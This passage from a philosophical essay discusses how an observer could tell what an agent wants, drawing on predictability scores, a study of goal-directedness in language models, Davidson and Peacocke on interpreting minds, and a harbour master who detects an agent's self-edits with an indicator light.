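An agent that always turned north would score 1 bit for the goal of going north, and one that turned at random would score 0. An agent that always turned south would also score 1 bit for that goal, because the score depends on predictability, and an agent that always fails is as predictable as one that always succeeds. The measure therefore does not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity.

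The score also depends on how long the observer watches. An agent that swaps desires about once in 100 choices will score close to 0.28 bits over most runs of twenty. Over many thousands of choices it will go north about half the time, so it will score close to 0 for either port alone. Someone who looked only at the long record might conclude that the agent had no aims. An observer who expected one goal to explain the whole history of Roden's agent could make the same mistake.

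Tom Everitt and others tried to separate ability from motivation in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They measured how well language models performed the parts of a task, calculated how well each model should do on the whole task, and compared this with how well it did. Most models did worse than their measured abilities allowed. This method avoids guessing how capable a system is, but it requires the system's abilities to stay the same between the tests and the task.

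### Looking inside

An observer who can't tell from the agent's behaviour what it wants might examine how it is built. Davidson and Dennett both think that an interpreter doesn't need to look inside. Byrne discusses a possible exception from Christopher Peacocke, in which a human body has no brain and is controlled by a computer on Mars that consults an enormous list of what a typical human would do in each situation. Peacocke thinks the body has no beliefs, however convincing its behaviour. Byrne isn't sure that Peacocke is right, but if he is, inspecting a system could show that it has no beliefs even though it seems to have them.

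Anti-reductionists deny that inspecting a system could show which beliefs it has, at least without evidence from its behaviour. In "The Material Mind", Davidson imagines a complete physical specification of a person. *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* calls the story fanciful and objects that Davidson separates psychology from physics more than is warranted. An outsider could still collect rough correlations, as the agent can, but they would be no better a guide to the agent's next design than the agent's own.

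Inspection can be useful even without known correlations between the agent's structure and its desires. As with the backup, supervenience is enough, because the agent's desires stay the same as long as its structure does, except for attitudes that depend on its surroundings. Ordinary learning also changes the structure a little. Although the harbour master can't tell from the wiring what the agent wants, he can tell whether it has been edited since he last worked that out.

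This makes a large difference to the agent in the bottom row of the table, which has an even chance of swapping desires before each choice. Suppose the harbour master has a light that flashes whenever the agent edits itself, and that the swaps are its only edits. In about a quarter of cases, there will be no flash between three choices in a row. If all three are turns north, he can put the odds at 64 to 1 on what the agent wants. If the light then stays off, he can predict another turn north with a probability of 0.79, whereas without the light he could only guess.

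If the agent made thousands of small edits between choices, the light would flash all the time. The harbour master would then need to know which edits affect the agent's desires, which he could learn only by watching what it did after each kind of edit.
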